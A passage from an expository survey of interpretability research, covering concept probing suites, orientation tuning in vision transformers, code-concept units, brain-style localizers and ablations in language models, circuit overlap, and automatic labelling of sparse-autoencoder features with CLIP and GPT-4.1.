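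Li and colleagues report that the suite improves "concept coverage efficiency" by 20 times over ImageNet, the photograph collection on which many image classifiers are trained and tested. The term suggests the number of concepts covered per image, but their abstract gives no formula. ImageNet's standard training set has about 1.28 million pictures, 20 times the suite's 64,000, so the simplest explanation is that the suite covers about as many concepts as ImageNet with a twentieth of the pictures. This is an inference from the image counts, and Li and colleagues may have calculated the figure another way.

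On this reading, researchers gain by recording less data. Saving the whole residual stream of ViT-B/16 produces about 116 billion numbers for 64,000 images, compared with 2.3 trillion for ImageNet. The gain does not extend to circuit tracing, because with a dictionary of a given size, tracing the circuit for one photograph takes the same number of interventions whichever collection researchers used to train the dictionary.

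A collection of images can cover many concepts but still make them hard to separate, for example if it nearly always shows hummingbirds and bird feeders together. Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they searched an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 for shortcuts. For each concept, they compared the strength of its link to a class, estimated mainly from their dictionary's weights, with how often the concept was active in pictures of that class. They pooled pictures from ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome to avoid the bias of any one collection.

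"Graffiti" was strongly linked to "freight car", and "bird feeder" to "hummingbird", although neither pair was often active together in the pooled pictures. Chen and colleagues classed both links as spurious. Earlier research had found the same two shortcuts, which supports the method. However, the classification depends on the pool. If most freight cars in the pool had had graffiti on them, the same link would have counted as legitimate.

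### Tuning curves for orientation

A more controlled approach is to vary one property and hold everything else constant. Orientation is the classic example in neuroscience. In 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond best to lines at a particular angle. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) looked for the same preference in vision transformers.

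Their stimuli are gratings, which are patches of light and dark stripes that fade out towards the edges. At each point of the picture, the brightness follows

$$\text{brightness} = e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}\,\cos(2\pi f u + \phi)$$

Here $d$ is the point's distance from the centre of the patch, and $u$ is the part of that distance running across the stripes, which depends on the angle of the grating. The frequency $f$ sets how fine the stripes are, the phase $\phi$ shifts them sideways, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the patch. Mohan and colleagues used 36 angles spaced 5 degrees apart, four phases and five frequencies, for a total of 720 pictures.

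They turn the recordings into a tuning curve in three steps:

1. Average the unit's activation over all patches of the picture.
2. Combine the four phases by taking the root mean square, so that the exact position of the stripes doesn't matter.
3. Keep the frequency at which the unit is most selective for angle.

This leaves 36 numbers, one per angle. The orientation selectivity index summarises them:

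$$\text{OSI} = \frac{\left|\sum_k \tilde{r}(\theta_k)\, e^{i 2\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k \tilde{r}(\theta_k)}$$

where $\tilde{r}(\theta_k)$ is the response at angle $\theta_k$ minus the unit's lowest response. Each response becomes an arrow with that length, pointing at twice the angle of the grating. The angle is doubled because a grating looks the same after half a turn, so 0 and 180 degrees have to give the same arrow. The index is the length of the combined arrow divided by the total length of the separate ones. It is 1 for a unit that responds at a single angle.

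For example, a unit might have responses of 4, 2, 1 and 2 at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. Subtracting the minimum gives 3, 1, 0 and 1. The arrows for 45 and 135 degrees point in opposite directions and cancel, which leaves 3 out of a total of 5, so the index is 0.6.

The index can mislead in two ways. A unit with responses of 100, 98, 97 and 98 also scores 0.6, although its response barely changes with angle, because subtracting the minimum removes the baseline. A unit with responses of 4, 1, 4 and 1 clearly distinguishes horizontal and vertical stripes from diagonal ones, but it scores zero because its two preferred angles are perpendicular and their arrows cancel. It therefore helps to look at the curve as well as the score.

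Some units will also score well by chance. To account for this, Mohan and colleagues shuffle the angle labels many times and recompute the index for each shuffle. The real score is the best of five frequencies, so they take the best of five for each shuffle too. A unit counts as selective if fewer than about 5% of the shuffles match or beat its real score. About one in twenty units with no preference should still pass, so a layer's share of selective units is meaningful only if it is much larger than that. Even random weights can favour some angles, so Mohan and colleagues used the untrained network as a baseline when they followed a network through training.

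They applied the test to single units and to features from sparse dictionaries. They trained each dictionary on 256 photographs rotated by random angles. Upright photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than diagonal ones, and a dictionary trained on them could have picked up that imbalance.

Mohan and colleagues used a separate score for whole layers. For every pair of gratings, they measured how much a layer's activations differed and how far apart the angles were, then calculated the correlation between these two differences. The score is high when gratings at similar angles produce similar activations.

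In most of the networks, this score rose in the early layers and fell later, much as orientation selectivity in primates peaks in the primary visual cortex and declines in higher areas. The main differences were between training methods. DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without labels, kept a high score through about 60% of their depth. AIMv2, which learns to predict an image piece by piece, lost it within the first 10%. In MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, the score was still rising at the last layer. Larger and smaller versions of the same network had almost identical profiles, except for AIMv2, whose larger versions are wider but not deeper.

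Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training method has the strongest effect on orientation selectivity. That is plausible, but their main comparison uses only one large network for most methods, and the networks also differ in their training data. They isolated the effect of training data only in networks that learn from captioned images.

A deep layer can have a low similarity score and still encode orientation, because other properties account for more of the differences between its activations. Mohan and colleagues also fitted a linear formula to predict each grating's angle from a layer's activations. It accounted for more than 95% of the variation in angle in every layer of every network, including those where the similarity score had already fallen.

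The similarity score has some practical value for choosing which layers to retrain. Mohan and colleagues retrained the later layers of six networks for new tasks, starting from various depths. The best starting depth was at or very close to the layer where the score peaked. This suggests that the score reflects something real about how functions are divided among the layers, though the experiment did not disturb the orientation-selective units themselves.

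The gratings allow precise measurements of one property, but the results may not carry over to photographs. A unit with a sharp preference for 45-degree stripes might respond even more strongly to a zebra or a staircase, neither of which is among the 720 pictures. A full set of tuning curves would also need separate stimuli for colour, motion and every other property of interest, and a concept like "school" has no obvious smooth scale.

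### Controlled text for programming concepts

Text is easier to control than photographs, because a researcher can keep a word and change its role. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) used this to test whether units in a language model respond to a Python construct, such as a `for` loop, or only to the word "for".

The model is a small eight-layer transformer that OpenAI released in 2025. Most of its MLP units output exactly zero on any given input, which makes it easier to tell whether a unit is active. Wilam tested 106 concepts, of which 43 are syntactic constructs, such as loops, imports and function definitions, and 63 are built-in objects, such as `int` and `print`.

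Each prompt is a piece of valid code that combines one construct with one built-in. Each combination has 50 versions, which use variable names from different fields, such as finance or biology, and place the code inside a function, inside a class or on its own. Some versions have unrelated code before or after. The 63,800 prompts correspond to 1,276 combinations. Wilam gives 1,276 as the product of 43 and 63, but that product is 2,709. If the prompt total is right, the prompts cover fewer than half of the possible combinations.

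To find the units for a concept, Wilam recorded the 2,048 MLP outputs in each layer at the last token of every prompt and then filtered them:

1. A unit counts as active if the size of its output exceeds a threshold, which ranged from 0.001 to 0.5.
2. For each combination, a unit stays if it is active in at least a set share of the 50 versions (20%, 50% or 80%).
3. For each construct, a unit stays only if it has survived with every built-in. For each built-in, it must have survived with every construct.

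The last step takes an intersection across contexts. Wilam calls this marginalising, though that term normally means averaging, which is much less strict. A unit that is active in `for` loops with 62 of the 63 built-ins would have nearly the same average as one active with all 63, but the intersection excludes it.

All 106 concepts kept at least one unit at every combination of thresholds. Wilam argues that random patterns would have left no units, and takes this as evidence that every concept has dedicated circuitry. A simpler explanation may be that some units are active on all Python code. Such a unit would survive every filter and appear in all 106 circuits without representing any of the concepts.

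Checker prompts are a stricter test because they contain the keyword without the construct. For example, `break` might appear in a comment, a text string or the variable name `breakdown_count`. Wilam wrote 50 of these prompts for each of the 58 concepts with a suitable keyword (24 constructs and 34 built-ins). If a unit from the `break` circuit is also active on these prompts, there is no reason to think it represents leaving a loop.

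The table shows what share of each circuit was also active for the bare keyword, with the 80% consistency filter. The six simple constructs are statements that need no indented code beneath them, such as `import`, `break` and `pass`.

| Activation threshold | Layers | Constructs | Built-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | All, on average | 91.7% | 97.6% |
| 0.5 | All, on average | 90.2% | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | Layer 5 | 69.6% (six simple), 91.0% (18 others) | 97.0% |
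| 0.5 | Layer 5 | 37.5% (six simple), 41.8% (18 others) | 100% |

For most circuits, then, nearly all of the units also respond when only the word is present. Wilam emphasises the exception, the simple constructs in layer 5, where 62.5% of the most active units respond only to the construct. That is 10 of 16 units across six circuits, so a change of two or three units would alter the percentage substantially. The broader pattern is more secure because constructs had a larger concept-specific share than built-ins at all nine settings.

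The shares in the table probably overstate the effect of the keyword alone. Units active on all Python code would also be active on the checker prompts, and would be counted as responding to the keyword. At the high threshold, the 34 built-in circuits in layer 5 total only 36 units, about one each, and they could all contain the same unit. The filtering also disadvantages the built-ins, as Wilam acknowledges, because the intersection removes any response to `print` that depends on how the code uses it.

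Some units that seem specific to a construct may instead respond to longer or more elaborate code. Wilam's examples of checker prompts are single short lines, while the main prompts can include functions, classes and padding. Adding checker prompts that match the main prompts in length and layout and lack only the construct would help rule this out. Wilam did not ablate any units, so it is also unknown whether the model uses them when it processes the construct.

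## Finding concept-selective units by contrasting two conditions

Wilam first collected the units that were active on a Python construct, then checked them against prompts without it. A localizer instead uses the comparison to select units, keeping only those that respond more to one set of stimuli than to a closely matched set. Ablating those units then tests whether the network depends on them.

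### The localizer in brain research

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of which brain regions are active. Reading a sentence uses vision and attention as well as language, so activity during reading does not by itself show which regions handle language. In the standard solution, which Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues published in 2010, participants read ordinary sentences and lists of made-up words, such as "LUT REE UMLY LOND". Visual areas respond about equally to both, so subtracting one response from the other leaves little activity there. The regions that respond more to sentences make up the language network, which is mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes.

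Lesions provide the causal evidence. People with severe aphasia from damage confined to these regions can still do arithmetic, reason, and work out what other people think.

A second localizer targets theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people, by contrasting false-belief stories with false-photograph stories. In one false-belief story, a family leaves a tied game because of rain, and the game then resumes and ends 5–3 while they are on the subway. The participant must judge what the family believes the score is. In a false-photograph story, the outdated information is in a picture or text, such as old novels that describe a country as rich although it has since become poor. Both kinds of story require the participant to keep an outdated description separate from the present facts, but only false-belief stories attribute that description to a mind.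 Ten stories of each kind are enough to find the relevant regions in one person's brain.

### Running a localizer on a language model

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied these localizers to language models, using the neuroscientists' own sentences and stories. The language version has five steps:

1. Run the model on 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 non-words. (A person in a scanner typically sees 96.)
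2. Save the output of every block at the last token. LLaMA-3-8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 coordinates each, which makes 131,072 units.
3. Calculate for each unit how reliably its activation differs between the two conditions.
4. Keep the top 1%, or 1,310 units.
5. Set them to zero and test the model's language ability. Repeat with the same number of randomly chosen units.

Step 3 uses Welch's t-test:

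$$t = \frac{\bar{a}_S - \bar{a}_N}{\sqrt{s_S^2/n_S + s_N^2/n_N}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_S$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the unit's average activations on sentences and non-words, $s_S$ and $s_N$ are the standard deviations, and $n_S$ and $n_N$ are the numbers of stimuli. Suppose a unit averages 3.0 on sentences and 2.8 on non-words, with a standard deviation of 1 in both conditions. With 240 stimuli per condition, $t$ is about 2.2. With ten per condition, the difference would need to be almost 1.0 to give the same $t$.

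The test compares the absolute values of the activations, so a unit that outputs 2 on every sentence and −2 on every list of non-words would show no difference, even though it separates the two perfectly.

This procedure takes little computation because the 480 forward passes score every unit at once, whereas ablating each of the 131,072 units separately on the same stimuli would take about 63 million passes. But the top 1% always contains 1,310 units, even in a model where no unit distinguishes sentences from non-words, so evidence that the selected units are specialised has to come from the ablation.

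### What happens without the language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues studied 18 models and used ten of them in the language experiments. They tested these ten on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which cover grammar, and on GLUE, which covers broader understanding. The table gives the average score over all ten models and three benchmarks.

| Share of units set to zero | Language units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
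| None | 73% | 73% |
| 0.125% | 61% | 73% |
| 1% | 45% | 71% |

Removing a small share of a model's units can severely impair its language. In Gemma-2B, zeroing 46 of about 37,000 units lowered accuracy from 81% to 56% on BLiMP, a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair, where guessing would give 50%. With 1% of its units removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with a string of "fool"s. When random units were removed instead, it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog".

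The selected units also responded to new stimuli much as the brain's language network does. They responded most strongly to sentences and less to scrambled words and to "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with invented ones. They also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to natural language. Randomly chosen units responded differently.

It is harder to show that the ablation damages language in particular. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units fails at any task posed in words, because it cannot understand the input. Neuroscientists can separate language from arithmetic because people with aphasia can still do sums. The ablated models show no comparable spared ability, so their failure is hard to distinguish from a general breakdown.

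Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suggest a cause for such a breakdown. Language models contain a few outlier units with activations up to 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer. Even rounding these activations can ruin a model's output. If the localizer picks outliers, setting them to zero would give later layers an input unlike any in training, and the model would fail regardless of what those units represent.

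The localizer's use of $t$ values weakens this objection. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 multiplies the difference and the standard deviations equally, so the $t$ value stays the same and an outlier doesn't reach the top 1% just because its activations are large. But an outlier can still be selected if its activation differs reliably between sentences and non-words, and ablating it then does damage out of proportion to that difference. Comparing with random units doesn't rule this out, since a small random sample will usually miss the outliers.

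The results for Gemma-2B would fit this account. Ablating 184 random units had almost no effect on BLiMP, but ablating 368 lowered the score by nine points, as expected if a few units are critical and a larger sample is more likely to include one. A better control would ablate units that have equally large activations but respond the same way to sentences and non-words.

### Units for grammatical agreement

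A sentence and a list of non-words differ in many ways, including vocabulary, meaning and grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) instead compared pairs of nearly identical sentences in which only one is grammatical, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". They took the pairs from BLiMP, which contains 1,000 for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they selected the units that responded most differently to the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights.

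The selection was consistent. When they split each phenomenon's pairs in half and ran the localizer on each half, the two sets of units overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. As a control, they took only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and the overlap fell to 1.03%, about chance level. If outlier units ranked highest regardless of the contrast, this overlap would have been high too.

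For the ablations, they selected units on 500 pairs and measured accuracy on the other 500. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Ablation | Selected units | Random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% of units, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% of units, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% of units, set to a mean value | 7.88 | 5.82 |

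The selected units did more than five times as much damage as random ones at 0.5%, but only about a fifth more at 5%. Going from 1% to 5% added 7.6 points of damage for selected units and 11.0 for random ones. There is therefore no sign that units ranked just below the top 1% matter more than randomly chosen ones, and the useful information seems to be concentrated at the very top of the ranking.

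The gap also shrinks because zeroing more units erases much of the residual stream. These units are coordinates of the stream, so setting one to zero after block 10 erases everything the first ten blocks wrote there. Zeroing a random 0.5% of the units in a 32-block model erases about 15% of the coordinates at least once, and zeroing 5% erases about 81%. Damage on that scale would impair almost anything the model does, so we can learn little about grammar from a comparison at 5%.

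The test in the last row of the table does not answer the outlier objection. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced the activation of every ablated unit with the same number, the mean over all units in all layers. Using each unit's own average would have been gentler than setting it to zero, but an outlier's average can be far from the overall mean. In five of the seven models, the overall mean was almost zero, so the test was nearly the same as setting activations to zero. In GPT-2 XL, it was often well away from zero, which may explain why ablating random units became so much more harmful.

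The effect also varied widely between models. When the top 1% of units were ablated, Gemma-3-4B lost 20.9 points, Mistral-7B lost 12.7, and DeepSeek-7B lost only 0.8. The other four models lost between 3.9 and 5.5 points. Ablation did not reduce performance more on phenomena for which the localizer reliably found the same units.

The main finding is that different kinds of grammatical agreement share more units with each other than with other grammatical phenomena. In English, a verb agrees with its subject ("the keys are"), a determiner with its noun ("these keys"), and a pronoun such as "herself" with the person it refers to. The units for any one kind of agreement overlapped by 15% to 23% with those for the other kinds, but by only 6% to 8% with those for other phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category within the models, not just in linguistics.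 They found similar patterns in Russian and, less uniformly, in Chinese. Across 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units for subject-verb agreement.

In one control, they replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another word of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the grammar correct. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, which is close to the overlap between different kinds of agreement and higher than the overlap with other grammatical phenomena. Some "agreement" units may therefore respond to any word that doesn't fit the sentence. To test the shared units more directly, one could ablate units selected on subject-verb agreement and check whether the model also starts to write "these key".

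### Theory of mind and arithmetic

The results are weaker for more abstract abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the theory-of-mind localizer with its ten stories of each kind. They also adapted a localizer for the brain's multiple demand network, a set of regions that become more active as many kinds of tasks get harder. This localizer contrasts 100 addition and subtraction problems using numbers from 100 to 200 with 100 easier ones using numbers from 1 to 20.

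Researchers tested ten instruction-tuned models and judged that three had specialised units for demanding reasoning and four had them for theory of mind. In Phi-3.5-Mini, ablating the arithmetic units lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics questions from 40% to 32%, while ablating random units resulted in 42%. In Qwen2.5-3B, either ablation lowered accuracy by about nine points.

The theory-of-mind benchmark, ToMi, has stories in which someone moves an object. In false-belief questions, a character was absent at the time and should look in the old place. In true-belief questions, the character saw the move. Three of the models show how differently the ablation can turn out:

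| Model | Question type | Intact | Theory-of-mind units ablated | Random units ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | False belief | 79% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | True belief | 66% | 62% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | False belief | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | True belief | 59% | 57% | 60% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | False belief | 51% | 18% | 18% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | True belief | 86% | 98% | 97% |

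Mistral's results are roughly what one would hope for. In Qwen, random units mattered far more than the selected ones. Phi's false-belief score fell well below the 50% expected from guessing, while its true-belief score rose almost to 100%. A model that simply names the object's latest position would score this way, so a drop on false-belief questions alone could come from a shift towards one answer rather than the loss of a specific ability.

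Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 11 language models and 5 vision-language models of 3 to 90 billion weights. They used the same two localizers but three benchmarks for each ability. For each model, they ablated the top 1% of units, the bottom 1%, and 15 random sets.

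Ablating the top units did not cause a significantly larger drop than the controls on any benchmark. With only 5 to 11 models in each comparison, a modest effect could have gone undetected. The comparison between the two localizers is more worrying. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, ablating the units from the arithmetic localizer lowered performance more than ablating those from the theory-of-mind localizer, the opposite of the expected result.

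On the mathematics questions, the bottom units mattered significantly more than the top or random ones. Jamaa and colleagues found this surprising because they regarded the bottom units as the least active during the task. But they selected these units by the lowest $t$ values, which are strongly negative and belong to units with higher activations in the control condition, here the easy sums. Such units may well contribute to arithmetic. The formula they give also keeps the sign of each activation, so a unit with strongly negative activations on hard sums would rank at the bottom too. Units with a $t$ near zero would have made a better control because they respond about equally to both conditions.

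This explains one odd result but doesn't show that the localizer works, since the top units still did no better than random ones. Jamaa and colleagues suspect the stimuli are the problem. Addition and subtraction cover only a small part of mathematical reasoning, and with only ten stories, some units will rank at the top by chance. The hard sums also contain longer numbers, so a unit that responds to three-digit numbers would look like one that responds to difficulty.

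To address the shortage of stimuli, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, took four kinds of material that had activated the theory-of-mind network in fMRI studies: false beliefs, intentions in conversation, economic games, and moral judgements. They had GPT-5 write 100 new examples for each condition. They pooled all the targets and controls in a localizer, and also used a stricter conjunctive rule from neuroscience. Such rules generally require a region to pass several contrasts separately, which helps exclude units that respond to a quirk of one kind of story.

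With this material, Tsvilodub and colleagues report causal evidence for theory-of-mind units, which the ten-story localizer had mostly failed to provide. They also argue that models use some of the same machinery for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, such as working out what a speaker means by an indirect remark, though they describe the evidence for this as suggestive. Across 48 models, accuracy on the two kinds of task correlated at 0.68. In a further analysis that controlled for general language ability, theory-of-mind scores still predicted pragmatic scores better than language scores did.

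The negative result of Jamaa and colleagues may therefore be due more to the ten stories than to the models. Using more stimuli makes the selection of units less noisy, but it doesn't make the effect of an ablation easier to interpret, so the outlier objection also applies here unless the controls rule it out.

### Circuits instead of lists of units

Hanna and colleagues have a second objection, which would hold even if no ablation harmed unrelated abilities. If removing a set of units makes a model worse at a task, those units are at least partly necessary for it. They may not be sufficient, and the set may leave out other units the task needs. A circuit also has to be faithful, meaning it can do the task by itself.

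They used circuits to ask whether language models have a separate language network. Five of their tasks were formal, concerning the form of language, such as continuing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are". Five were functional and required knowledge or reasoning, such as naming the capital of France. They estimated the importance of every edge in five models with EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, and kept the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reached at least 85% faithfulness. On average, the circuit for subject-verb agreement contained 0.7% of a model's edges, and the circuit for a task about coloured objects contained 3%.

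They compared circuits by intersection over union (IoU), the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two circuits of 100 edges each with 20 in common have an IoU of 20/180, or 0.11. The median IoU was also 0.11 between a formal and a functional task, and only slightly higher, at 0.15, between two formal tasks. A unified language network should produce much more overlap between formal tasks. Much of the overlap came from MLPs, all of which appeared in every circuit.

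Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness there. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional ones, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 between tasks of different types. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, the formal tasks formed their own cluster. The separation was stronger when they built circuits from whole components or single neurons. Even so, a circuit for one formal task typically restored only about a tenth of the performance on another.

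The agreement study found a similar result with a different method. No unit in any of its seven models ranked in the top 1% for all 67 grammatical phenomena, and the most widely shared unit did so for 52. Both results suggest that grammar in these models depends on many partly overlapping mechanisms. The contrast between sentences and non-words is too broad to separate these mechanisms.

Circuits do not replace localizers for every task. Hanna and colleagues' method needs a task the model already performs well, an answer they can score from the next token, and a closely matched altered input. They left out social reasoning because models were generally poor at it, so their results don't settle the dispute over theory-of-mind units.

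### Choosing units by their influence

To select units, researchers can also rank them by attribution instead of contrasting their activations, as Hanna and colleagues did for their single-neuron circuits.

A localizer and attribution can rank the same two units in opposite orders. Suppose unit P averages 5 on sentences and 1 on non-words, but no later layer uses it. Unit Q averages 1.2 on sentences and 1.0 on non-words, and each change of 1 in its activation changes the output by 10. If the two units are equally variable, P's $t$ value is 20 times Q's, so a localizer would keep P and could easily drop Q. Attribution multiplies the change in activation by the gradient, which gives 0 for P and 2 for Q, and only ablating Q would change the output.

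If real models contain many units like P, a localizer may fail because its contrast picked units that carry information about the task without affecting the answer, so its failure doesn't show that the models lack specialised units. This explanation would fit Kryvosheieva and colleagues' finding that units can respond very consistently to a grammatical phenomenon without being especially important for it.

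Ablation results from the two methods are not directly comparable, however. Attribution selects units that appear to affect the answer, so ablating them would be expected to lower the score on that task. The informative result is how little the ablation affects other tasks. A localizer selects units without using the model's answers, so a large drop in accuracy is a more independent finding, provided that outliers don't explain it.

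Attribution also requires an output to explain. To find units for "yellow", a researcher would have to choose a score that depends on yellow, such as the logit for "school bus". This would find units that matter for school buses, which might include units for wheels or windows. A localizer requires only pictures that differ in colour, and it finds units that respond to the difference whether or not the label depends on it. Researchers can use a localizer to find units that respond to yellow, then use attribution to estimate which of them affect the label.

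## Putting names to units and features

A localizer starts with a concept and finds the units that respond to it. Training a sparse dictionary instead produces thousands of numbered features that still need names. Chen and colleagues used 6,144 features per layer, or 73,728 for a twelve-layer network. To interpret a feature, they looked at the images that activated it most strongly and a map of where in each image it was active. They list the need for human inspection as a limitation of their method. At one minute per feature, inspecting all 73,728 would take over 1,200 hours.

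### Matching features to words with CLIP

An early automatic method, Network Dissection (2017), compares a unit's activations with images in which people have labelled the concepts. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* points out that this limits the names to concepts the labels cover. CLIP-Dissect (2023) needs no labelled images because it uses an image-and-text model to compare pictures with words.

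Li and colleagues also use CLIP for this in ViSAE. Their concept reading has three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the network's activations for the probing suite's images.
2. Match each feature to a word in the suite's vocabulary, using CLIP.
3. For a new image, run the encoder and look up the names of the active features.

The second step works because CLIP puts images and text in one shared space. One part of CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar when the text describes the image. Researchers usually compare the lists using cosine similarity.

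Li and colleagues' slides illustrate the matching without a formula. A simple version scores each name $c$ for a feature $k$ by

$$\text{score}(k, c) = \frac{\sum_i a_k(i)\,\cos(u_i, t_c)}{\sum_i a_k(i)}$$

Here $a_k(i)$ is the feature's activation on image $i$, $u_i$ is CLIP's list for that image, and $t_c$ is its list for the name. The score is an average similarity that gives more weight to images that activate the feature more strongly. The feature gets the name with the highest score.

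Suppose a feature is active on three pictures and there are two candidate names:

| Picture | Activation | Similarity to "yellow" | Similarity to "vehicle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 5 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Taxi | 4 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Lemon | 3 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0.251** | **0.241** |

The feature gets the name "yellow", although "vehicle" fits the two strongest pictures better. The lemon decides the result.

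Researchers only need to do the matching once. Reading a new image then takes one forward pass, one run of the encoder and a look-up. In Li and colleagues' examples, feature 1354 in layer 11 is named "cat" and feature 4375 in layer 6 is named "dotted fur".

Li and colleagues report that, by their own measurement, their probing suite improves "interpretation accuracy" by 28.7% over existing concept sets. Their abstract doesn't name those sets or explain how they scored accuracy. The slides mention human evaluations and a comparison of concept quality, so people may have judged the names. The gain could be either relative or in percentage points. From a baseline of 50%, the first would give about 64% and the second almost 79%.

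### How a feature gets the wrong name

The simple version of the matching gives every feature a name, even if no word in the vocabulary fits. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) compares several vocabularies for naming directions in CLIP's weights. One of them, TextSpan, has 3,498 entries and is coarse, so it often lacks a word for a fine detail. The naming method then has to choose a more generic concept or combine several that fit less well. Some directions in CLIP encode nudity and violence, and a vocabulary that leaves out such words for safety reasons cannot identify those directions.

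ViSAE's larger vocabulary includes words with similar meanings, such as "red" and "reddish" or "jumping" and "hopping", whose similarity scores will often be nearly equal. Two features that respond to the same thing could therefore get different names and appear in a circuit as two concepts.

CLIP's own errors can also produce wrong names. In the example, if CLIP gave "vehicle" an extra 0.02 on every picture, the feature would be named "vehicle", with a score of 0.261. Subtracting each name's average similarity over the whole image collection would remove this constant bias, but not errors that depend on the picture. Żukowska and colleagues studied one such error, in which written words cause mislabelling. A feature that responds to printed text might therefore get the name of an object that the text mentions.

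Another concern is that the network in Li and colleagues' examples is itself a CLIP vision transformer, so it may share mistakes with the model that names its features. If CLIP associates huskies with snow, a feature that responds to snow could be named "husky", and the circuit would appear to rely on the dog when it relies on the background. Using an unrelated model to choose the names would make shared mistakes less likely.

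Even if CLIP were perfect, the probing images could share a second property. If those in the example had included the bus and the taxi but no lemon, the scores would have been 0.244 for "yellow" and 0.274 for "vehicle". The same problem arises if researchers look only at the few images with the highest activations. Li and colleagues illustrate their named features with the top three images for each, which is too few to rule out a shared background or colour.

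### Testing whether a name predicts the activations

A high CLIP similarity shows that a name suits the chosen images, but not that the feature will respond to other images of the same thing or stay off when the thing is absent. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) test both properties directly in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, with a measure they call semantic label quality.

The test uses up to 100 new images on which the feature is active and up to 100 on which it is not. A multimodal language model (GPT-4.1) is given only the label and the images, and decides whether the label applies to each one. If the label is "glasses" and the model's answers match the feature's activity on 150 of 200 images, the accuracy is 75%. The main score is F1, which combines precision (how often the feature is active when the model applies the label) with recall (how many of the active images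 the model applies the label to). Random answers score about 50%.

Meissen and colleagues first checked the measure on concepts with known names. They trained probes for attributes of computer-generated faces and had a language model label the probes' directions from example images. These labels scored 85.2%, compared with 88.2% for the attributes' real names. The naming procedure therefore works well when a direction corresponds to one clear concept.

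Labels for sparse features scored much lower, at around 60% to 71% in most settings with several example images. On the same collection of faces, the best result was 67.2%. The procedure could name the trained probes' directions, so the lower scores probably come from the features more than from the procedure. Many of the features may not correspond to anything a short phrase can describe. The test is also strict, because any activation above zero counts as active. A feature that responds strongly to glasses and faintly to many other things would score poorly under the label "glasses".

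The choice of example images also affected the labels. Meissen and colleagues compared the most strongly activating images with a random selection from a wider range of activations. On tissue slides, the strongest images scored 63.6% and the best wider range scored 69.9%. On satellite images, the scores were 65.0% and 71.2%. The strongest images did worse because they can be outliers. For example, a feature for pale staining could be most active on empty slides, which are pale but are poor examples of pale tissue. There was almost no difference for the faces, which come from a controlled synthetic collection with fewer such outliers.

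They also varied the comparison images, which are supposed to show the language model what the feature does not respond to. The table gives the F1 scores for labels written by GPT-4.1.

| Comparison images | Faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 67.8% | 67.3% |
| Random images with low activation | 65.9% | 68.4% | 69.6% |
| Generated images that differ only in the concept | 67.2% | 60.5% | 65.2% |

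The generated images come from a model that Meissen and colleagues built to redraw a picture with one feature changed. These images improved the labels for faces, where the model can remove a hat or a pair of glasses and leave everything else in place. They made the labels worse for satellite images, where a concept such as "open water" may fill the whole picture and has no obvious opposite. Choosing real images that closely resembled the active ones worked worse than choosing at random in all three collections, presumably because real pictures that differ in only one respect are rare.

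GPT-4.1 both wrote and judged these labels, so errors common to both steps could have raised the scores. The risk seems limited, because the same judge gave similar scores to labels written by a different model, Qwen3-VL. With random comparison images, Qwen's labels for faces scored 66.9%, slightly above GPT-4.1's.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* matches features to concepts that people have marked in images, then checks the matches by changing one attribute at a time in synthetic images. This method doesn't rely on a language model's judgement, but it can only assess concepts that someone has annotated.

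### How much depends on the network

Researchers often compare dictionaries by training several on one network. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng used ImageNet images to train 60 sparse autoencoders on five vision transformers of the same size, which had learned from images in four different ways. They scored each autoencoder on seven measures and calculated how much of the variation in the scores came from the transformer and how much from the autoencoder's settings.

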